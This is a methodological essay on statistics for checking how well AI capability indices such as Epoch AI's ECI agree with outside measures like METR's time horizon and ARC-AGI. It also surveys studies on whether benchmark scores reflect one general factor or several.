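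## Measuring how well the index and the outside measure agree

Several statistics summarise how well models' scores on an index match their scores on an outside measure. These statistics respond to different kinds of mismatch, so an index can do perfectly on one and fail another. In an invented example, the best models of six successive years score 15, 19, 26, 36, 49 and 65 on an index, and 5, 27, 34, 36, 43 and 65 on an outside test.

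### Rank correlation

Rank correlation measures whether two measures put the models in the same order. For the most common version, Spearman's ρ, the evaluator ranks the models on each measure, takes the difference d between each model's two ranks, and computes

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and no two models tie. The result is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the example both measures rise every year, so every d is 0 and ρ is 1.00.

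Epoch AI uses rank correlation to compare benchmarks because saturation makes the relationships between them non-linear. But rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps between models.

Spearman's ρ also penalises mistakes between neighbours only lightly. Suppose an index orders eight models correctly except that it swaps the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. Every d is then 1 or −1, and ρ is still 0.90. Eight models form 28 pairs, and the index gets 24 of them right, so its pairwise accuracy is 86%. *EvalBuilder* (2026), which examines whether language models can build efficient benchmarks, uses this statistic among others. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, is 0.71. Both ρ and τ are rank correlations, so a reader who sees only "rank correlation 0.90" or "rank correlation 0.71" could easily think that these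 describe two different indices.

Most disagreements occur between models that are close in rank. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) found in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* that two benchmarks can agree well over a wide range of models but poorly over the few best ones. They recommend reporting agreement at several resolutions, such as over groups of 5, 10 and 20 models adjacent in rank. Only the results for the smallest groups are of much use to someone choosing between the current leading models.

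### Linear correlation

Linear correlation, or Pearson's r, uses the scores themselves:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x and y are a model's scores on the two measures, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages across all models. The result is 1 if all the points lie on a rising straight line. In the example, the top of the fraction is 1,750 and the bottom is √(1,834 × 1,930), or about 1,881, so r is 0.93.

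Unlike rank correlation, Pearson's r falls when the spacing differs between the two scales, but only slightly. The numbers from 1 to 10 correlate with their squares at 0.97, even though the steps between the squares grow from 3 to 19. If capability had risen in equal steps and an index had recorded the squares, a chart of the index would show sharp acceleration, and r would still be very high.

The range of models also affects r. In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) compared two meters that measure how fast people can breathe out. Across all 17 people r was 0.94, but it was 0.88 among those with readings below 500 litres a minute and 0.90 among those above. It was lower in both groups because the same errors look larger when the readings span a narrower range. Epoch AI warns of the same effect with AI models.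 Its data on METR's time horizon run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

### Removing the time trend

Newer models are generally better at most things, so an index and an outside test will correlate even if they have nothing else in common. The height of a child born in 2020 would also correlate with a capability index. To see whether the two measures share more than a rising trend, the evaluator fits a straight line to each one over time and compares the deviations from the lines. In the example, both lines are the same, rising 10 points a year.

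| Year | Index | Outside test | Trend | Index minus trend | Test minus trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 5 | 10 | +5 | −5 |
| 2 | 19 | 27 | 20 | −1 | +7 |
| 3 | 26 | 34 | 30 | −4 | +4 |
| 4 | 36 | 36 | 40 | −4 | −4 |
| 5 | 49 | 43 | 50 | −1 | −7 |
| 6 | 65 | 65 | 60 | +5 | +5 |

Multiplying the last two columns row by row gives −25, −7, −16, +16, +7 and +25. These add up to 0, so the correlation between the deviations is 0. The formula for partial correlation gives the same answer without the table:

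r(xy, t) = (r_xy − r_xt × r_yt) / √((1 − r_xt²) × (1 − r_yt²))

Here t is the release date. The index and the test correlate with release date at 0.977 and 0.952, respectively. The product of these two correlations is 0.930, which equals the entire correlation between the index and the test.

The index and the outside test differ in their yearly gains. The index gained 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 points, a steady acceleration, while the test gained 22, 7, 2, 7 and 22. Across the first three yearly scores, the index rose by 5.5 points a year, and across the last three by 14.5, a slope ratio of 2.6. The test rose by 14.5 points a year in both periods, a ratio of 1.0. Someone relying on the index would report that progress had become more than twice as fast, but the test does not support that, even though the two measures have a perfect rank correlation and a linear correlation of 0.93.

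Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, made this adjustment to twelve benchmarks from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard by regressing each benchmark on release date and analysing the residuals. Zhu doesn't treat time as noise, because newer models also have better data, algorithms and training, so the part of the scores that follows release date contains real progress. A correlation of 0 after the adjustment therefore means that the data's only evidence for the index is that both measures went up, though the index may still have tracked six years of progress.

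Subtracting a straight-line fit also removes only the linear part of a trend. If two measures both speed up, their deviations from the line will both be positive at the ends and negative in the middle, and will correlate for that reason alone. This correlation is useful for checking whether progress accelerated, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the index can identify the better of two current models. For that question, it is safer to compare only models released at about the same time, which is possible if there are several from each period.

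The index and the test may both reflect model size as well as time. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main dimension statistical models extract from benchmark scores can be little more than a stand-in for model size. The same formula can remove the effect of size instead of date, but developers of the leading models mostly don't publish their models' sizes.

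With few models, removing the effect of any variable will change the correlation somewhat. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) compared nine tests of persuasiveness on fifteen models and used a placebo to check for this problem. They removed general capability from the rankings, recorded how far the correlations moved, and then repeated the calculation with 2,000 random orderings of the models in place of capability. A shift counts as evidence only if it is larger than the random orderings usually produce. Evaluators could run the same check on release dates by shuffling them.

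### Agreement needs common units

Correlation does not measure agreement, as Bland and Altman pointed out about the many medical studies that used it to judge whether a new instrument could replace an old one. Two instruments agree when they give the same readings, but their correlation is 1 whenever the points lie on a rising straight line. Bland and Altman give the example of calipers that measure fat under the skin. If one doctor records the reading and another records half of it, the two sets of numbers correlate perfectly but can't be used interchangeably.

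Bland and Altman proposed taking the difference between the two readings for each person. The average difference is the bias, and about 95% of differences should fall within

average difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

They called these the limits of agreement, and rounded 1.96 to 2 in their calculations. For the two breathing meters, the average difference was only −2.1 litres a minute, but the standard deviation was 38.8, so the limits were −79.7 and 75.5. One meter could therefore read about 80 litres a minute above or below the other, which is unacceptable for clinical purposes. The correlation of 0.94 between the meters did not show this disagreement.

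ECI points, percentages and hours are different units, so an evaluator has to link the scales before subtracting one reading from another. One way is to use Epoch AI's rough figure of five ECI points for each doubling of the time horizon. GPT-5 has an ECI of 150 and a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so a model with an ECI of 155 should have a horizon of 4 hours and 34 minutes. If METR instead measured 3 hours and 14 minutes, the horizon would be half a doubling short, and the two measures would disagree by 2.5 ECI points.

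If nobody has published a conversion, the evaluator can fit one, for example by matching the averages and standard deviations of the two measures. Matching the averages forces the average difference to 0, so the evaluator can no longer use the same models to detect a bias. It is better to fit the conversion on one group of models and calculate the differences on another. A straight-line conversion changes only the zero and the unit, so it can't correct for a curved relationship between the measures.

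The index and the test in the six-year example have the same average and the same yearly trend, so they can appear to be linked already. Their differences are 10, −8, −8, 0, 6 and 0, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 7.3. This puts the limits of agreement at about ±14 points. At 10 points a year, that is almost a year and a half of progress in either direction.

### Residuals

The limits of agreement summarise the size of the disagreement but not its pattern. As *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments* notes, they assume that the average and spread of the differences are the same along the whole scale. To check, the evaluator looks at the residuals, one per model:

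residual = actual outside score − outside score predicted from the index

The evaluator can predict the outside measure from the index with a straight line, or with a logistic curve if the outside measure is a percentage. Residuals that are positive at both ends and negative in the middle, or the reverse, show that the relationship bends. A drift in the residuals over time is more worrying for claims about progress. If recent models keep scoring lower on the outside test than their index values predict, either the index has started to overstate their capability or the test has started to saturate. Residuals that are high for one developer's models suggest a difference in training or testing. The evaluator needs further evidence to tell which measure is at fault.

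Bland and Altman advise plotting the difference between two linked scales against the average of the two readings. Any chance error in the index is also part of its difference from the test, so plotting that difference against the index would show a pattern even if no real one existed.

Residuals also show which individual models are worth investigating, which a correlation coefficient can't do. For GDPval, a benchmark of paid professional work, Zhu lists the eight models whose scores were furthest from what the other benchmarks predicted. Two of them, variants of Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6 27B that don't reason at length before answering, did better than predicted. The other six did worse, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Llama 4 Maverick falling furthest short. Zhu thinks GDPval may reward a kind of agentic skill that the other benchmarks capture only indirectly.

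### Predicting a benchmark left out of the fit

So far the evaluator has described data already in hand. Prediction is harder to pass by luck or by adjusting the method until it fits. For an index like the ECI, the procedure is to

1. remove one benchmark, and any close relatives, and refit the index without them;
2. divide the models that took this benchmark into, say, five groups;
3. estimate the benchmark's difficulty and slope from four of the groups;
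4. predict the scores of the fifth group from their index values, and repeat until every group has had its turn.

Suppose four of the groups give the benchmark a difficulty of 148 and a slope of 0.10. A model in the fifth group with an index value of 155 should score 1 / (1 + e^(−0.7)), or 67%. If it actually scores 60%, the error is 7 percentage points. The usual summary of all the errors is

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

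R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as giving every model the average score, and negative for less accurate ones.

Information about the held-out scores must not get into the fit. Zhu used factor analysis, which finds the dimensions a set of scores has in common, instead of the ECI equation, and therefore repeated both the scaling of the scores and the full factor analysis within each training group. However, the study held out its four economic benchmarks one at a time, so the other three, which are closely related, stayed among the predictors. Zhu notes that withholding all four together would be a stricter test.

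The result also depends on how the evaluator divides the models between fitting and testing. If the division is random, the fitting set will usually include models both older and newer than the one being predicted, which makes prediction fairly easy. If the evaluator fits on models up to a certain date and predicts later ones, the test is closer to how people use an index, and a change in the relationship between the index and the outside measure will show up as a run of errors in one direction.

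An index can predict an outside benchmark well because developers prepared for all the benchmarks alike. R² is uninformative for a saturated benchmark, where errors of one or two points can make up most of the remaining variation in scores.

### How many models are enough

All these statistics are uncertain when there are few models, and there usually are. The standard way to get an interval for a correlation is to convert it to a quantity whose error is easier to calculate:

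z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

For a correlation of 0.80 over eight models, z is 1.10 and the standard error is 1 / √5, or 0.45. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives 0.22 and 1.98. Converting these back to correlations gives a 95% interval of about 0.22 to 0.96, so the true correlation could be anywhere from nearly negligible to nearly perfect.

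| Models | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.80 |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.22 to 0.96 |
| 15 | 0.49 to 0.93 |
| 30 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

Removing the time trend reduces the effective sample size by one model, so the standard error becomes 1 / √(n − 4). If the six years of the example were real data, the interval around the adjusted correlation of 0 would run from −0.88 to 0.88. Six models would be far too few to tell whether the two measures were related. Perlitz and colleagues recommend at least ten models, chosen at random from the whole range. Even ten would give an imprecise estimate, since the interval for an unadjusted correlation of 0.80 would start at about 0.34.

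The formula also assumes that the models are independent observations. Models from one developer share data, methods and often a base model, so they tend to have the same strengths and weaknesses. In the extreme case they are one model at different settings, like the separate ARC-AGI-3 scores of GPT-6 Astra at each level of reasoning. A rule of thumb from survey sampling gives a sense of the effect. If n models come in families of m, and models in the same family resemble one another with a correlation of c, they are worth roughly

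n / (1 + (m − 1) × c)

independent ones. With 24 models in six families of four and a resemblance of 0.7, that is 24 / 3.1, or about eight. The rule is exact for averages and only approximate for correlations, but it suggests that the first row of the table may describe such a study better than the third.

A more precise remedy is to resample whole families. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) covered 53 models from 31 families. To calculate an interval this way, a computer draws families at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the models in each family it draws, and recalculates the correlation. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. As a simpler check, Zhu repeated the analysis with one row per base model, which cut the sample from 96 to 89.

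### What counts as good agreement

Perlitz and colleagues found no consistent standard for how strongly two benchmarks must correlate to count as agreeing. One study they cite required a rank correlation of 0.7, and another required 0.8 for both rank and linear correlations. The 0.8 threshold is stricter for rank correlation, because in Perlitz and colleagues' data Pearson's r (linear) was typically about 0.2 higher than Kendall's τ (rank) for the same pair of benchmarks. On their fitted line, a τ of 0.70 corresponds to an r of about 0.81.

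They suggest deriving the threshold from data instead. The evaluator calculates how well many other benchmarks agree with the same reference, and accepts a new one if its agreement is no more than one standard deviation below the average. If the others average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.08, the threshold is 0.67. This adjusts for the range of models, but it only shows that the new measure agrees with the reference about as well as the others do, which is weak evidence of validity if they all agree mainly because of a shared trend.

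Evaluators should choose the threshold, the models and the statistic before they see the results. Zhu predicted in the study plan that adjusting for release date would lower the share of common variation carried by the main factor by at least 15 percentage points. The drop was 14.9 points, and Zhu reported the prediction as not met. Zhu kept the threshold even after it turned out to rest on a misreading of Kearns. The 95% interval ran from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7, so the data could not have settled the question. Evaluators should therefore apply a threshold to the lower end of the interval rather than to the best estimate. This makes the threshold much harder to meet in small studies. For the lower end to be above 0.7, a study needs about 14 independent models if the observed correlation is 0.90, and about 75 if it is 0.80.

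**The ceiling.** Noise limits how well two measures can agree, even if they capture exactly the same thing. Evaluators often estimate a test's reliability by splitting its questions into random halves and correlating the scores. The highest correlation one can expect between measures a and b is

√(reliability of a × reliability of b)

If the two measures have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, noise limits their expected correlation to a ceiling of about 0.79, so an observed correlation of 0.75 would be close to the maximum. Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling estimates what it would be without noise. Dementaviciute and colleagues compare the corrected figure with 0.7, a common reference value for two measures of the same construct. In their study, the correction barely raised the average agreement, so noise was not the main reason for the low correlations they found.

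Splitting the questions doesn't capture every source of error. In one test by Dementaviciute and colleagues, lifting a limit on message length produced a ranking that correlated with the original at only 0.21. A similar method gives the closest agreement possible in units of measurement. Bland and Altman took two readings with each breathing meter. The variation between repeats implies that noise alone would have produced limits of agreement of about ±50 litres a minute, compared with the ±78 they observed, so adjusting either meter could not have brought the limits for single readings below about ±50.

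An index should also predict the outside measure better than a simpler baseline does. In the six-year example, the year alone correlates with the outside test at 0.95, slightly higher than the index's 0.93. Real indices can do better. When Zhu predicted the economic benchmarks from release timing and model scale alone, R² was 0.46. The plain average of the other benchmarks raised it to 0.77, removing a little under 60% of the error that the simpler predictors left. The best single benchmark is another useful baseline, but the evaluator has to pick it in advance or on a separate group of models, because the best of a dozen benchmarks will look good partly by chance. If that benchmark predicts as well as the index, combining the tests has not improved the measurement, though the index may still be worth having because it covers more models.

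How much agreement is enough depends on what people want to do with the score. The standards below are proposals that combine these considerations.

| Use of the index | What to compare | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models of different generations | Spearman's ρ | Lower end of the interval above 0.7, and a better match than order of release |
| Ranking current models | Pairwise accuracy among models released at about the same time | Clearly above 50%, above the best single benchmark, and near the ceiling |
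| Stating the size of a gap | Differences after linking | Errors in gaps smaller than the gap in question |
| Stating a change in the pace of progress | Slope ratios on the same models | Similar ratios, and residuals that don't drift over time |

The standard for gaps is stricter than for single scores because a gap includes the errors of two models. If the linked differences have a standard deviation of 2 ECI points, the gap between two models can be off by 1.96 × √2 × 2, or 5.5 points. Confirming a lead of five points, roughly one doubling of the time horizon, would require a standard deviation of 1.8 or less. Part of that error comes from the outside measure, so an index can miss this standard even if its own error is small enough to meet it.

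Slope ratios don't depend on a scale's unit, so an evaluator can compare an index in points with an outside measure in doublings of the time horizon without linking the two scales. The evaluator does have to choose between hours and doublings before calculating the ratio, because a horizon that doubles every year has a constant slope in doublings but an increasingly steep one in hours.

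## What validation studies of AI benchmarks and indices have found

Few studies compare a capability index with a measure outside it. Most examine how benchmarks correlate with one another to test whether a single number can summarise them. The answer affects how well ARC-AGI can serve as a check on an index. If models differ in only one general ability, an index that doesn't match ARC-AGI results has probably mismeasured that ability. But if ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles also draw on a second ability, even a perfect index of the first wouldn't match the results.

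### The Epoch index and the time horizon

Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizon. For models with both measures, they fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon on a random 60%, then predicted the horizons of the rest with an R² of 0.85.

Single benchmarks mostly did worse than the index. Twenty of the 38 shared fewer than five models with METR's data, which was too few to test. Among the other 18, the median R² was 0.62, and GPQA Diamond reached 0.75. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², which is surprising because it is a software benchmark and METR's tasks are mostly software work. Six benchmarks beat the index, including FrontierMath at 0.97, but none of them shared more than 13 models with METR's data, about half as many as the index did.

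The index predicts the horizon better than a typical benchmark does, and for more models. But the split was random, not by date, and the R² includes the upward trend that the two measures share. The result is therefore good evidence that the index ranks generations of models correctly, but much weaker evidence that it correctly ranks models released within a few months of one another, or that the index and the horizon would show the same change in the pace of progress.

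### How well benchmarks agree with one another

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations among 15 benchmarks, chosen so that every pair had at least five models in common, and found a median of 0.73. When it sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs across categories. A model that is good at mathematics is therefore usually good at coding too, which is one of Epoch AI's reasons for having a single index. The ECI's median correlation with these benchmarks was 0.90, with a range of 0.46 to 0.96, but all of them are inputs to it.

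The medians are more stable than the correlations for individual pairs. With five models, for example, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.43 to 0.98.

The long time spans that Epoch AI warns about raise these correlations and make different categories look more alike than they are. If every benchmark correlated with release date at 0.7, removing the effect of date would lower the correlation within categories from 0.79 to 0.59 and across categories from 0.68 to 0.37. The gap between the two would double from 0.11 to 0.22. Someone choosing between models released at about the same time may therefore find that skill at mathematics predicts skill at coding less well than the published medians suggest.

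### Benchmarks that share a name

Desai and colleagues tested whether benchmarks meant to measure the same concept agree more with each other than with other benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, and labelled each benchmark with the concept its makers said it measured. They dropped four benchmarks that no longer separated the models and four on which the ranking depended heavily on how models formatted their answers.

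Except for summarisation, the category a capability benchmark was labelled with made little difference to how it ranked models. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as with rankings on other reasoning benchmarks.

Desai and colleagues then repeated the test with individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted which questions a model would get right, once with a single ability score for both benchmarks and once with a separate score for each. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the prediction ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate scores raised AUC by 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. Separating reasoning from knowledge therefore helped no more than separating one reasoning test from another.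 The method can detect a real difference, since separate scores raised AUC by 0.062 when one benchmark measured how often models refuse harmful requests and the other how often they refuse harmless ones.

Scores on safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated weakly or not at all. BBQ is supposed to measure social bias, but its accuracy scores ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. In a typical question, Maria and John both go to the gym, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that it can't be determined. A model may pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

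In a regression on all pairs of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the regression used only two scoring categories, benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, a shared concept no longer predicted higher agreement.

This suggests a third reason why an index and ARC-AGI might disagree, which is that ARC-AGI's coloured grids and games differ in format from most of the tests behind an index. Format alone may cause some of the disagreement, but the study can't show how much, because it covered only single-turn text tasks and nothing like the games of version 3. Desai and colleagues also did not remove the effect of general ability before comparing concepts. Reasoning and knowledge may therefore look inseparable because stronger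 models are better at both, even if there are smaller, real differences between the two abilities.

### The evidence for one general factor

The argument for a single index resembles one the psychologist Charles Spearman made about people in 1904. He observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general intelligence behind all of them. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied the same kind of analysis to AI models. For the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, the first principal component (the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation) accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with typically 40% to 60% in human tests.

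Other studies have found that a single factor explains a lower but still large share of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* put the share at about half in the data behind the ECI. Zhu and Kearns each extracted several factors and calculated how much of the variation shared between tests was due to the largest factor.

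| Study | Data | Share of the largest dimension | After removing release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% | 77% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | 74.5% of shared variation | 59.6% |
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 subtasks of one benchmark | 72% of shared variation | |
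| Epoch AI | ECI data, benchmarks since 2023 | about 50% | |

These shares sound more impressive than they are. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first principal component accounts for

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

of the variation. After Krakauer removed the time trend, the five benchmarks correlated at 0.71 on average, and the formula gives (1 + 4 × 0.71) / 5, or 77%, exactly the share in the table. A large first component is therefore mostly a restatement of a high average correlation, not a separate piece of evidence. Five benchmarks that correlated at only 0.5 would still produce a share of 60%.

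The last column is more informative because it shows that much of the general dimension remains after controlling for release date. A model that is better at mathematics than others of its age also tends to be better at science and coding. This is the best support for using one number to compare models released at about the same time.

Benchmark scores can correlate even if models have no single underlying ability. Epoch AI describes two possibilities that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" case, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only improve performance on these tasks together. In the "contingent" case, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* offers another explanation, that most current benchmarks measure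 the same thing and leave other abilities out.

If benchmark scores reflect a deep general capability, ARC-AGI should agree with a good index, and a mismatch would point to a fault in one of them. If the correlation between benchmarks is instead contingent on what developers work on, a model could fall short on ARC-AGI simply because its developer had not worked on such puzzles. Epoch AI suggests checking whether an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for correlates with the general dimension. ARC-AGI was once close to being such a benchmark, but developers have since trained on similar puzzles. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks on which the top models do badly get more attention. If so, an evaluator who picks a famous hard test is more likely than average to find that it disagrees with the index.

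### The evidence for several

Krakauer argues that the general dimension has been weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven released from April to September 2024, and 64% among four released after reasoning models arrived. But these samples are small, and Krakauer accepts that the last is too small to confirm a second factor. Zhu's much larger sample, taken in July 2026, gives little sign of a collapse. Its first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variation across twelve benchmarks.

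Krakauer also removed the first component and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. This is mostly a result of arithmetic, not evidence of trade-offs between abilities. When all the benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. With five benchmarks, that forces the average correlation to about −1/4, regardless of the models. The remaining positive correlations are more interesting. Competition mathematics was still correlated with graduate science (0.59), and school arithmetic with writing code (0.53).

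A larger study, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), compared six possible structures using over 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks. It fitted each structure to the models' answers to individual questions, then tested how well it predicted answers that had been held back. A single general factor achieved an AUC of 0.90. Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark, achieved 0.95 but did not explain why the benchmarks correlate. The study adopted a structure with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark, which also achieved 0.95 and fitted the correlations better than the single factor did.

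An even more flexible version, which allowed the factors to correlate, fitted the correlations best but achieved an AUC of only 0.77 on the held-back answers, evidently because it had fitted noise. An evaluator can always improve the fit by adding dimensions, and so can't tell from the fit alone how many there are.

If every benchmark has its own factor, ARC-AGI presumably has one too. Some mismatch with the index is then normal, and evaluators should ask whether a model's mismatch is larger than usual for an outside benchmark. Hardy and colleagues also found that the general factor measures improvement with model size more reliably than ordinary scores do. The rate at which ordinary scores rose with size varied so much with the benchmark and other circumstances that its reliability was only 0.53, compared with 0.97 for the general factor. This is encouraging for an index meant to measure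 rates, although the study measured improvement with size among open models, not improvement over time at the frontier.

### What several dimensions add to prediction

Kearns tested whether the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size, using the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles about logic, language and everyday knowledge. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explained some of the correlation but far from all.

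Kearns then compared three ways of predicting scores on a subtask left out of the fit:

- a scaling law, which uses only the model's size;
- principal components of the other 18 subtasks;
- a combined model, in which size influences several hidden capabilities, and these produce the scores with some error.

Kearns fitted each method's relationship to the left-out subtask on the weakest 80% of models, then predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. People do something similar when they use an index to anticipate how the next generation of models will perform. The average squared errors were 3.561 for size alone, 1.473 for the components and 1.156 for the combined model, so benchmark scores clearly carry information beyond size. The difference between the components and the combined model was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single subtask on working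 out when events happened.

All three methods were less accurate for the strongest models than for the ones used in the fit. The combined model's error rose from 0.860 to 1.156, and the scaling law's error more than doubled. An evaluator who predicts ARC-AGI scores for the newest models should also expect larger errors, so a few of these alone do not show that the index is flawed.

The combined model also appeared to have no single dominant factor. Its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation, whereas the largest factor in a standard factor analysis accounted for 72%. The logistic curve seems to have caused this difference, because a version that used the same curve but left size out gave almost the same split of 41%, 37% and 14%. Kearns attributes the difference to treating size separately. In Zhu's data, a similar transformation instead raised the largest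 factor's share to 91.8%. The general factor's share depends so much on the data and method that I would not treat any one of these percentages as a fact about AI models.

Zhu used two different tests to check whether benchmark scores reflect one dimension or several. The study started with 421 configurations on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, each a model at one reasoning setting, and 96 of them had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or long tasks with tools, and Zhu wanted to know whether these economic benchmarks measure something the others don't.

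The structural test was whether a separate economic factor remained after removing the effect of release date. By a common rule, a factor counts only if it is larger than expected from random numbers. Only the general factor passed. The second factor had a size of 0.91, below the minimum of 1.57.

The predictive test withheld one economic benchmark at a time. A plain average of the other eleven predicted it with an R² of 0.771, and using three factors raised this to 0.808. The improvement in squared error was 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055. More than one dimension was therefore useful for prediction, even though the structural test found only one.

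Zhu attributes the disagreement to the different standards. With 96 configurations, a second factor has to be fairly large to stand out from random numbers, but even a small gain in prediction can be statistically clear. The extra factors also improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, so they don't represent a specifically economic ability. The improvement appeared only with linear prediction methods. With methods based on decision trees, which predicted less accurately overall, the single index did better.

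Zhu proposes that anyone introducing a benchmark run the two tests on it, and they would suit ARC-AGI well. The first test is whether the benchmark forms its own factor after the effect of release date is removed, and the second is whether several factors predict its scores better than one index does. If ARC-AGI passed both, it would be measuring something distinct. If it passed only the second, it would share finer structure with the other benchmarks but not measure a separate ability. If it passed neither, it would mostly be another measure of general progress, and its scores should agree closely with the index.

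The extra dimensions hardly matter for most rankings. A plain average already gives a high R² of 0.771, and including them raises it only slightly, to 0.808. But a measure's rate of change can shift even when its ranking stays nearly the same. Zhu cites a price index built from benchmark scores. Removing benchmarks flagged for contamination barely changed the ranking (rank correlation 0.998) but shifted the index by 0.49 log points a year.

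### Claudiness and the domain-specific indices

Besides the general dimension, Epoch AI found a second one in the ECI data that was on the border of statistical significance. Benchmarks of computer use and long tasks had positive weights on it. Those with negative weights included a test of video understanding, the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and VPCT, in which a model predicts from a picture which bucket a falling ball will land in. Epoch AI named the dimension "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

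Anthropic had concentrated on coding and agents, and its models had not become as strong at advanced mathematics or vision. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world. A model's score on an outside test may therefore depend on who developed the model. If an evaluator checks an index against a visual puzzle test and most of the recent models in the sample are Claude models, the index may seem to overrate recent models in general when the mismatch only reflects Claude's weakness in vision. The pattern may not last, though. Claude Opus 5 scored almost four times as high as GPT-5.6 on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, despite being slightly behind it on ARC-AGI-2.

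Epoch AI's indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity measure models' capabilities in each domain on the ECI scale. *Domain-specific ECI* describes the method, which keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimates only the models' capabilities, using scores from one domain. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a Math ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. Because the general ECI contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, Epoch AI refits the whole index with 34 of them added before estimating capabilities in that domain.

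According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude had a software index above their general ECI and a mathematics index below it. By Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the shortfall in mathematics had shrunk to less than one point.

The same method can express an ARC-AGI result in ECI points. A model with an ECI of 150 should score about 72% on version 1. If it scored 50%, its capability estimated from ARC-AGI alone would be 145.4, which is the benchmark's difficulty and 4.6 points below the model's ECI. An evaluator could then check whether that gap is unusual compared with the same model's gaps in mathematics and software. Epoch AI requires at least two benchmarks per domain because a single benchmark is too noisy.

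The domain indices cannot show whether one domain is progressing faster than another. The general fit sets the difficulties and slopes of the mathematics benchmarks so that models' scores on them match their overall capability as closely as possible. If all developers made extra progress in mathematics, the fit would absorb most of it by changing those difficulties and slopes, and the Math ECI would still rise at about the general rate. For the same reason, an ARC-AGI index built this way could show that one model's or developer's results were unusually high or low for their overall capability, but not that the ECI as a whole was rising too fast.

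### People, models and abstract puzzles

The clearest evidence that benchmarks measure more than one ability comes from comparing people with models. Most people score near 100% on ARC-AGI and little better than chance on graduate science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. A single ability score for each test-taker cannot reproduce both results.

An August 2026 refit of the ECI gives each test-taker four abilities and includes groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and a score depends on the weighted sum, so a person can outscore a model on one benchmark and score lower on another. For example, suppose there are only two abilities, and a person has 2 for puzzles and −1 for knowledge, while a model has −1 for puzzles and 2 for knowledge. On a test that depends only on puzzle ability and has a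 difficulty of 0, the logistic curve gives the person 88% and the model 27%. On an equally difficult test that depends only on knowledge, the person gets 27% and the model 88%.

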